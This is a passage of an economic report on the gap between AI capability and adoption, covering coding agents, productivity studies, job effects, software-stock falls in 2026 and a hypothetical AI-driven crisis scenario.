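p is the chance of success and T is the time a person would need. They estimated the slope, β, at −0.27, which means that a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a certain length succeeds on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. Data from METR, an organization that tests AI on software and research problems, give a much steeper slope of −1.08, so the same increase in length would reduce success from 60% to 34%. When the slope is steep, each better model starts to succeed at tasks of a particular length that earlier models failed, whereas a shallow slope means it does somewhat better on tasks of all lengths. METR's problems usually have a definite right answer, which may explain part of the difference.

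Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. If that pace continued, by 2030 they would succeed at most tasks in the survey 88% to 97% of the time. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. They conclude that governments and workers have several years to prepare.

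That conclusion holds for capability, but use could still jump. Suppose a piece of work consists of five tasks in a row, with nobody checking the results in between and errors independent of each other. An AI agent that succeeds at each task 70% of the time completes all five 17% of the time. At 90% per task it completes all five 59% of the time, and at 97%, 86% of the time. An employer who needs most of the work done correctly would have little use for the agent for years, then quite suddenly find it worth having. If many employers have similar standards, they could adopt it at around the same time.

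The survey also made the work easier than it is in an office, because each prompt contained all the information the model needed. Finding that information and getting permission to use it can be a large part of the work of integrating AI. The models could not open files or ask colleagues questions. The survey may also understate current capability, because its newest models date from 2025 and stronger agents have been released since.

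### How widely and how deeply people use AI

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Adoption Monitor, last updated in November 2026, collects adoption surveys. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) covers employees. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) includes Census Bureau figures for businesses. McKinsey asked companies about profits for *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

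| Who | What they report | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Any use of generative AI, at work or at home | 62% | Stanford, May 2026 |
| Generative AI users | Daily use | about 25% | Stanford, 2026 |
| US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |
| US employees | Daily use at work | 16% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |
| US businesses | Any use of AI | about 25% | Census Bureau, late 2026 |
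| Companies surveyed | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey, 2026 |

Basic use of AI grew from almost nobody to 62% of Americans in the three and a half years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. That is an average of nearly 18 percentage points a year, so growth in the fastest year was at least that high. Hybrid corn peaked at about 25 points a year in Iowa, while dial telephones spread at about 3. An easier product triggered the growth in AI use, which began only about two years after OpenAI started selling software developers access to earlier language models in 2020.

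Daily use has grown much more slowly. About 15% of Americans, a quarter of the 62%, use AI daily, an average rise of about 4 points a year. Among businesses, adoption is above 60% in computing and publishing but far lower elsewhere. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit was no higher in McKinsey's 2026 survey than before.

Business leaders do not expect a rapid rise in AI adoption. In a survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4% of firms, on net, expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Firms in most of the countries forecast a fall in their use of generative AI. These forecasts could easily be wrong, as employers' forecasts of remote work would have been in 2019. The 4% figure also excludes increased use at firms that already have AI, which could be large.

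### Is the gap growing?

Models' success rates in the Mertens survey rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Over roughly the same period, Gallup and one academic survey show the share of workers using AI at work still rising toward half, while another academic survey shows a decline. Together with the flat profit figure, these results suggest that capability is growing faster than use.

However, heavy users may be closing the gap. A year before Anthropic's June 2026 survey report, most use of Claude was conversational, but people now increasingly give it long tasks to complete. Anthropic's revenue has also grown far faster than the number of people who use AI at all. Unused capability is probably accumulating in the many firms that use AI lightly or not at all, while the heaviest users make fuller use of each new model. Confirming this would require measuring capability and use repeatedly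 on the same set of tasks, with a ceiling that rises as the models improve.

Anthropic gives some idea of how heavily a company can use AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. As employees adopted the agents, they wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, which would be hard to explain if the capability were not real.

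But Anthropic's use of agents is now limited by how much attention its staff can give them. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, so many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents instead. A firm with less expert staff would probably reach this limit sooner. Because Anthropic sells the agents and has every reason to use them, its experience is a rough guide to how far a willing adopter can go, but not to how much an average firm is missing.

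### The dispute over slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can do more than people use it for. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new method affects the economy only after several stages, each of which can move only so fast. Developers must turn the method into products, people must learn to use them, and organizations must adapt to them. Much of the learning can happen only through real use, and it is slow where mistakes are dangerous.

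Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor usually suspected an infection. A hospital that adopted such tools as fast as developers released them would harm patients, so caution is sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such caution, along with regulation and the reorganization of work, to spread AI's effects over decades.

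Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved changing roles and workplaces around it. These firms had begun the changes within about four years of ChatGPT's launch, whereas most American factories took decades to adopt unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor.

Patel objects that firms bring in new workers all the time, even though new workers are harder to integrate than software. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he pointed out that employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, and argued that they would already be buying AI on a similar scale if it were as capable as a person. Patel had tried to use models for simple text work, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The results were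 about seven out of ten, and he couldn't coach the model to do better as he would a new employee, so he still hired people.

This is a strong argument against the idea that today's models are drop-in workers that firms have overlooked, but a weaker one against slow diffusion in general. Firms have had generations to develop contracts, training and insurance for human employees. Before using its first AI agent, a firm has to work out who may give the agent access to confidential files and who is liable for its mistakes. Hiring another person can therefore be easier than deploying a first agent, even if deploying more agents will eventually be easier than hiring.

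Amodei gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which is very easy to set up. Large companies could use it as readily as start-ups, but they adopt it many months later because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. Senior managers also have to understand why it is worth spending, say, $50 million, and then explain to the managers below them how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Even so, Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology.

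Amodei's example addresses Patel's point because start-ups and large firms can buy the same model. The model's ability therefore cannot explain why large firms adopt it later, unless it works much worse on their older and more complicated software. The delay he describes is also much shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for the whole economy, but programmers are unusually willing to try new software, and Amodei was describing his own customers.

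Amodei conceded part of Patel's case too. He did not think existing models were close to matching people in general, and he said their unreliable control of a computer screen was one of the things holding back deployment. He was also unsure how soon revenue would follow once there were models that did match people, and thought it might take one or two years, or conceivably five. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead, and he said that if it bought enough for tenfold growth and the growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. The head of an AI company has an interest in predicting rapid adoption, so his refusal to risk the company on it makes his doubts about the timing more credible.

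In November 2026, Patel changed position on a different question, how fast AI will advance. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research will then pack a great deal of progress into a single year. AI's rapid advance in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, persuaded Patel.

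None of this implies that current models have a lot of unused ability. Eleven days later, Patel still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and still thought that models are less useful because they learn poorly. Patel therefore expects a shock from systems that do not exist yet. Employers and workers might find that shock just as hard to absorb, but a survey of unused capability today would not detect it.

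### Jobs in late 2026

The American job market is weak but has not collapsed. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and unemployment was 4.0% (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Before that, employers had been adding only about 50,000 jobs a month (Lichtenberg, *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public*, 2026).

Few workers have lost their jobs in layoffs that employers blame on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported, which is about 5,000 a month and roughly 0.14% of the American workforce in total. The count depends on what companies announce, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may not mention AI's role. Goldman also estimated that building data centers had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, so AI's direct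 effect on the number of jobs could be positive so far.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US arrived at a larger number in a report covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). They found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and name AI as a possible cause. AI can hardly explain the start of the decline, which came five months after ChatGPT's launch, when few firms could have replaced anyone with it. Higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic are more likely causes of the early losses.

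Comparing occupations helps separate AI's effects from those of such causes. In its March study, Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment since 2022 among the most exposed workers relative to those with no exposure. Its method would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. For comparison, if employers dismissed everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%.

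Unemployment figures can miss people who never get a first job, because some stay in education or stop looking. Anthropic found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides stronger evidence, using payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. It found that employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% for the same age group, relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Experienced workers' employment was stable. The decline was concentrated where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it, and it did not depend on technology companies.

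Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found slower real wage growth where people used AI more, but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the adjustment was in employment and little was in pay. An average over workers of all ages could hide a fall in employment among the youngest, but that would not explain the different wage results.

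Firms' answers to Anthropic in late 2026 fit the payroll evidence better. Two-thirds of the 58 companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Neely (2026) notes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after introducing an agent. These companies are customers of an AI company, so the share hiring less because of AI is probably lower among firms in general.

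So far, AI seems to have hurt mainly people at the start of their careers, as happened when telephone companies stopped hiring young operators. Nothing in the national figures yet looks like a sudden shock. But when firms shrink only by not hiring, a good deal of automation can fail to show up in the unemployment rate.

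## Coding agents and software jobs, 2025–2026

AI adoption has gone further in software development than in any other occupation. At Anthropic, Claude wrote at most a few percent of new code before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. Productivity has risen much less, and researchers have struggled to measure the gain. Job prospects for young developers began to worsen around the end of 2022, before AI could do much of their work, so AI is probably only part of the reason.

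### Why software came first

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs the program to test it. Code is text, which is what language models produce. Most projects also have automatic tests, so an agent can find out within minutes that it has broken something and try again. AI companies can use similar checks in training to reward a model for working code. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he expected AI to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years. He was a little less sure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel.

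An agent can also learn much of what it needs to know about a project by reading the code. Amodei said a model could learn this way what a new employee might need six months to understand. Patel suspects few other jobs have such a complete written record. If so, fast progress in coding may not carry over to them. A video editor, for instance, spends months learning an employer's tastes, and hardly any of that is written down.

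A developer can install an agent on their own, try it on one small task and discard the result if it is bad, much as Iowa farmers could with hybrid corn.

### How quickly AI took over the writing of code

By October 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). In September 2025 Amodei put Claude's share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90 percent". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the firmer figures of low single digits before Claude Code, its coding agent, first appeared in February 2025, and over 80% of merged code in May 2026. (Developers merge code when they add it to the shared version of a program.)

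The rise from 3% to 80% in 15 months averages about 60 percentage points a year. A logistic curve fitted to those two figures goes from 10% to 90% in about 1.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for hybrid corn in Iowa. But Anthropic makes the tool and had strong reasons to use it. Its early figure probably also leaves out code that engineers copied from a chatbot, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

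Other programmers were using AI before agents arrived. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written functions (blocks of code) in 80 million contributions to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the functions that American contributors added in the programming language Python at the end of 2024.

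At ordinary firms, the number of developers using AI coding tools is better documented than the share of code AI writes. Dubach reported in March 2026 that the research company DX had surveyed 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies, and 92.6% of them used AI coding tools at least once a month. Adoption is therefore nearly universal, at least at the firms DX surveyed, but the amount of use must vary widely, since a monthly user might ask for one snippet or hand over whole projects.

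Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026 its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was more than $2.5 billion. That figure and the number of weekly users had both doubled in about six weeks. The longer series below covers all of Anthropic's products, so it is only a rough guide to coding revenue. The figures come from Amodei's interview, Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

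| Date | Anthropic's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $0.1 billion |
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion |

Revenue grew by about 40% a month between the end of 2025 and May, but by less than 8% a month between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again. Falling prices also hide some of the growth in use. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that rate, a customer could get two-thirds more done for the same money.

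### More code, but not as much more software

Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all the code a computer runs, and nobody measures productivity that way. Amodei agreed that the share of lines written by AI is a very weak criterion and listed harder ones: all of the lines, then 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and eventually a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He expects AI to meet them all quickly.

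Daniotti and colleagues' study shows that AI can write a large share of code without a similarly large increase in output. AI was writing nearly a third of the Python functions studied, but its adoption was associated with only 3.6% more code contributions per quarter.

One reason is that programmers spend most of their time on other things, such as deciding what to build and reviewing changes. If coding takes a share f of the work and AI makes it s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

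1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Amdahl's law says that speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole only in proportion to the time that part takes. Dubach puts coding at 25% to 35% of software work. If coding is 30% of the work, doubling its speed makes the whole job only 18% faster, and instant coding would make it only 43% faster.

The extra code can also pile up at later stages of development. CircleCI, which runs automatic tests for software teams, analyzed 28 million test runs. Activity was up 59%, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, but the median team got 7% less through to the main version of its program. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, a five-year low.

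### METR's experiments with developers

Between February and June 2025, the testing organization METR ran the best-known experiment on coding tools. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who submitted 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

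Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They knew their code very well and used tools that are now several generations old, so the trial is no guide to the effect of current agents. But the gap between belief and measurement remains a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them.

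METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers and 4% less among new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers.

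The blogger TFD (2026) used the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to look at tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These tasks took about 12% less time with AI, compared with 6% less across the whole sample. So the tasks missing from the experiment probably would have raised the average saving, although this analysis can't show by how much.

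METR then surveyed 349 technical workers. In early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People save the most time on tasks they might not have bothered with before, such as building a quick data display. METR warns that the sample was not random, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

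METR's latest experiment compared people using two different Claude models, so it didn't need to find anyone willing to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each person one of the models and gave everyone the same task of making a program for training an AI model run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up a program with a clear score is the kind of work that models do best, so the speed-up is probably smaller in most programming.

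### How much faster Anthropic works

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the true gain with a standard economic formula:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and N does not change, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

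The productivity gain depends heavily on whether new code is as useful as old code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they had AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in code output is only 4.4-fold after adjusting for this, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives about a twofold productivity gain. Engineers may also be writing code that is barely worth having. If coding took half their time and they kept the same mix of work, even instant coding could only have doubled their code output, so an eightfold rise means they took on much work they would previously have skipped. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

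AI research also needs computing power, which coding agents do not supply. If labor and computing each contribute as much as another researcher roughly estimates, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher speeds up research by only about 1.8 times. Amodei's estimates were much lower. He told Patel in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months before.

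METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

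These estimates are uncertain, but in all of them the gain from AI is now substantial at the company where AI use has gone furthest, though much smaller than the increase in the amount of code.

### What slowed large firms

Amodei told Patel that legal, security and management approvals still delay Claude Code at large companies, but less than they delayed earlier AI products. Many found it so useful that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, which they had not done when Anthropic sold them only direct access to its models.

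Even after approval, a firm may have to change its security permissions before an agent can reach the files it needs, or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei noted that the model can do this rewriting itself, but someone still has to notice the problem and ask. This partly supports the argument that AI can help with its own installation, since the model shortens the technical work but people still have to make the decisions.

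Developers also need time to learn to use coding agents. METR's respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but using coding agents for only seven months. Those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but this may be partly because people who find the tools useful are more likely to keep using them.

### Young developers and the hiring slump

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on developers by age. Its first version found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. Junior developers often get small, well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to hand to an AI.

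As with white-collar jobs in general, the decline began too early for AI to explain all of it. It started more than two years before Claude Code appeared. METR's first trial suggests that even the tools of early 2025 did little to help experienced developers, though chatbots may have been better able to replace beginners.

Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring fit the start of the slump better than AI does. Job adverts for software developers on Indeed more than doubled during the pandemic and peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, which made it more expensive for technology companies to fund growth. By mid-2025 there were about a third fewer adverts than before the pandemic.

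Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. A general hiring freeze would reduce both, so it could not explain why the exposed jobs shrank more. But this method can't fully exclude overhiring, because a firm that had recruited too many junior developers in 2021 would cut back on them in particular. AI probably accounts for a growing part of the decline since 2025, as agents have taken on more of the work, but not for most of the decline in 2023.

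*Much Ado About... What, Precisely?* reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no sign of disruption in the wider job market as of early 2026. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations had hardly changed since ChatGPT's launch. That measure would not show a shift from younger to older developers, because both belong to the same occupation.

Developer employment could also hold up as AI does more of the coding, if cheaper software leads customers to order more of it. Growing demand for calls similarly helped sustain the number of telephone operators in the 1920s.

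### Block's job cuts

On February 26, 2026, the payments company Block announced it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" and that a much smaller team could do more and do it better. Block's gross profit had risen 24% to $2.87 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

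Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning (Fortune, 2026) and gained 18% that day.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, objects that firms announcing such layoffs usually say only that they expect AI to cover the work. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he said. He argues that they say this because they think investors want to hear it. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, similarly suspects that some companies cite AI to make layoffs that correct past overhiring look like good news.

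Block's history partly supports this suspicion. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 as its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of its staff might lose their jobs in an overhaul tied to performance reviews. Block's workforce had more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, according to figures cited by Parameter, so it was still larger after the cuts than before the pandemic. Dorsey acknowledged that overhiring was part of the reason for the cuts.

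On the other hand, Block had invested heavily in AI and built its own agent, Goose. Dorsey said the change was already under way inside the company. Few firms cut nearly half their staff merely to correct overhiring. If Block keeps growing with fewer than 6,000 people and doesn't rehire for the same work, that would be stronger evidence that AI made the cuts possible.

Dorsey presented Block as moving before its rivals, and the visible pressure came from shareholders, so competitive panic does not describe the decision very well. The risk of panic was greater among other executives after they saw Block's share price jump. So far they have not followed on the scale Dorsey predicted. Companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI by October 2026, and Block's cuts alone account for about 2% of that total. If most companies had made similar cuts, the total would be far higher.

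If Cappelli is right about other companies, jobs could disappear faster than AI takes over the work, and employees would be hurt before adoption had caught up. Block gave the employees it dismissed 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, which is more than many employers would give but does not make up for the loss of a career.

### Stored capability or better models?

Most of the catch-up in software seems to have followed improvements in the models rather than drawn on capability that had gone unused. Code per person at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, when staff had the stronger Mythos Preview model, and later eight times. Over the six months to May 2026, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points to 76%. Anthropic's engineers could not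 have handed this work to Claude much earlier, because it would usually have failed.

METR's first trial supports the same conclusion. If experienced developers were slower with the tools of early 2025, those who ignored the tools were not missing much. Claude Code did make existing ability easier to use, by letting the model run code that engineers had previously copied and pasted, so some of the early growth did come from releasing an overhang, though even then the lag between ability and use was short.

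Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. This is hard to explain by better models alone, so some customers must have been catching up with capabilities that already existed. Many users can also adopt an agent at once when it becomes just reliable enough to trust, even if none of them had been slow to adopt it before.

A delay of a few months can now create a considerable overhang at large firms. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June. A firm still approving Opus 4.6 when Fable 5 came out would have missed the 1.8-fold speed-up that METR measured, at least on similar tasks. It could close the gap quickly once its staff had access. But firms finish their approvals at different times, so their jumps would add up to a smoother overall rise.

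More AI capability may be going unused outside software than within it. Rijo reports that employers spend an average of less than $75 a month on Claude for each employee who uses it for work other than coding. Many of these employees could probably do more with it. But their work often has no automatic tests and no equivalent of a codebase, so low spending could also mean that today's models are less useful to them.

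## The market falls of early 2026 and the debt behind AI

Investors can lose money on AI adoption before it happens, because share prices depend on expected future profits. In six trading days in late January and early February 2026, American software and services shares lost about $830 billion in value, although AI had barely affected the companies' accounts. By October, software shares had regained the year's losses. Lenders could also lose money if customers adopt AI too slowly, because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers and the income may arrive too late to repay the debt.

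### The fall in software shares

On Friday, January 30, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, to fields such as law and finance. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reported that some investors saw the tool as a possible replacement for widely used business software. The following Tuesday, the S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4%. It fell again on Wednesday, its sixth straight loss, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reported that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18% on Tuesday, and that its competitors RELX and Wolters Kluwer each fell 10% or more. The index's losing streak began two days before the plugins came out, so they cannot explain all of it.

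The plugins made Anthropic's existing AI easier to use for particular jobs. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a few days later (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*). Investors were therefore reacting to easier integration, one possible trigger of a sudden catch-up, rather than to a better model.

The wider decline lasted for months. By February 23, an investment fund that tracks software shares (ticker IGV) had fallen 35% from its high the previous September, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. It recovered a little in March, then fell to its lowest level since November 2023. On April 9 it was down more than 27% for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

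Investors worried mainly about how software companies charge. Many sell a license for each person who uses the product, so a customer that replaces employees with AI agents needs fewer licenses, however good the software is. Yet in mid-April, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that this danger showed far more clearly in investor sentiment than in the companies' results.

A small change in expectations is enough to cause a large fall. In a standard valuation formula,

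price = E / (r − g)

where E is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors require and g is the growth they expect in the long run. If r is 9% and g is 5%, a share costs 25 times next year's profit. If investors cut their growth forecast to 3.5%, it costs about 18 times next year's profit. The price has then fallen by 27%, about as much as the software fund had by April, with no change in next year's profit.

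### The recovery

The fund gained 41% between April 13 and October 12, according to Ehsan's *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (2026). That left it only 5% up for the year, because a share that falls 27% must rise 37% just to return to its old price. On October 12 the fund was still slightly lower than a year earlier. By late November, software shares had done about as well as chip shares since the start of the year, Emily Herbert (2026) reported in the Financial Times.

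Ehsan suspects that investors were mostly paying more for much the same profits, which would make the recovery fragile. But Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reported a sharp rise in the profits that analysts expected, so better business prospects probably explain at least part of it. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, calls the whole episode a misguided panic. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent.)

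Investors who sold near the April low clearly lost out, but the recovery doesn't show whether investors were wrong about the long run. That's because large customers often sign contracts for several years and have no reason to cancel licenses until they have fewer employees to use them.

### Citrini's scenario

On Sunday, February 22, while software shares were still falling, a little-known investment research firm published an essay about how much worse things could get. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), based on an idea by the investor Alap Shah, takes the form of a memo written in June 2028. Citrini presents it as a scenario rather than a prediction. In the scenario, AI works as well as its developers hope, and the economy suffers as a result:

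1. **Software, 2026.** Coding agents become good enough that companies can threaten to write their own software, and one buyer gets a 30% discount this way. Customers that dismiss 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licenses. The software companies lay off staff too and spend the savings on AI.
2. **Middlemen, late 2026 and 2027.** Consumers' AI agents compare every price, drop unused subscriptions and avoid card fees of 2% to 3%. Travel sites, insurers, delivery apps and card companies lose much of their profit.
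3. **Spending, 2027.** Professionals who lose their jobs take lower-paid work, which pushes down wages there as well. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. The top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%. A recession begins by the second quarter.
4. **Loans, late 2027.** Software companies that private investors bought with borrowed money begin to default. They include Zendesk, which makes customer service software and has a $5 billion loan. Life insurers that hold such loans come under pressure to raise capital or sell, and markets crash in November.
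5. **Housing, 2028.** In June, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 high. House prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco. Lenders begin to doubt the country's $13 trillion of mortgages, which they made on the assumption that borrowers would keep their incomes.

Citrini argues that nothing would naturally stop this spiral. In an ordinary slump, companies invest less, which normally slows the spread of new technology. But Citrini describes a company that cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. This lowers its total costs by $15 million, so weak sales give it more reason to buy AI. The 2007–2009 recession seems to have pushed some American firms to replace routine work in a similar way.

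### Reactions to the scenario

The Dow Jones index fell 821 points when markets reopened after the weekend. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* lists falls of 9% at the investment firm KKR, 6.6% at the delivery company DoorDash and nearly 13% at IBM. Citrini's essay had named KKR and DoorDash among the victims, so it may well have contributed to their losses. IBM's fall followed the release of another Anthropic tool. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the essay may have partly caused the week's decline.

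Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight that used current economic data to argue against the scenario (Fortune, 2026).

Money that a company saves on wages goes to other people. In Citrini's example, the company cuts wages by $30 million, pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers and keeps the rest as profit. The suppliers pay engineers, chipmakers and the builders of data centers, and shareholders can spend or invest the profit. Total spending falls only if these recipients together spend and invest less than the dismissed workers would have.

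AI should also make many things cheaper. A household whose income stays the same can buy more if legal advice, software and insurance cost less. Prices will fall less if companies keep the savings as profit, and lower prices do little for a household whose income has fallen but whose mortgage payment is fixed.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that, in the past, new kinds of work roughly made up for the jobs that automation removed. Citrini answers that AI will be able to do most of the new work too. This is the main point of disagreement, and past cases can't settle it because earlier machines, such as the automatic telephone switch, could do only one kind of work.

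Acemoglu also expects a much smaller effect overall. In 2024 he estimated that AI would change GDP by about 0.7% to 1.6% over a decade, assuming it spreads gradually.

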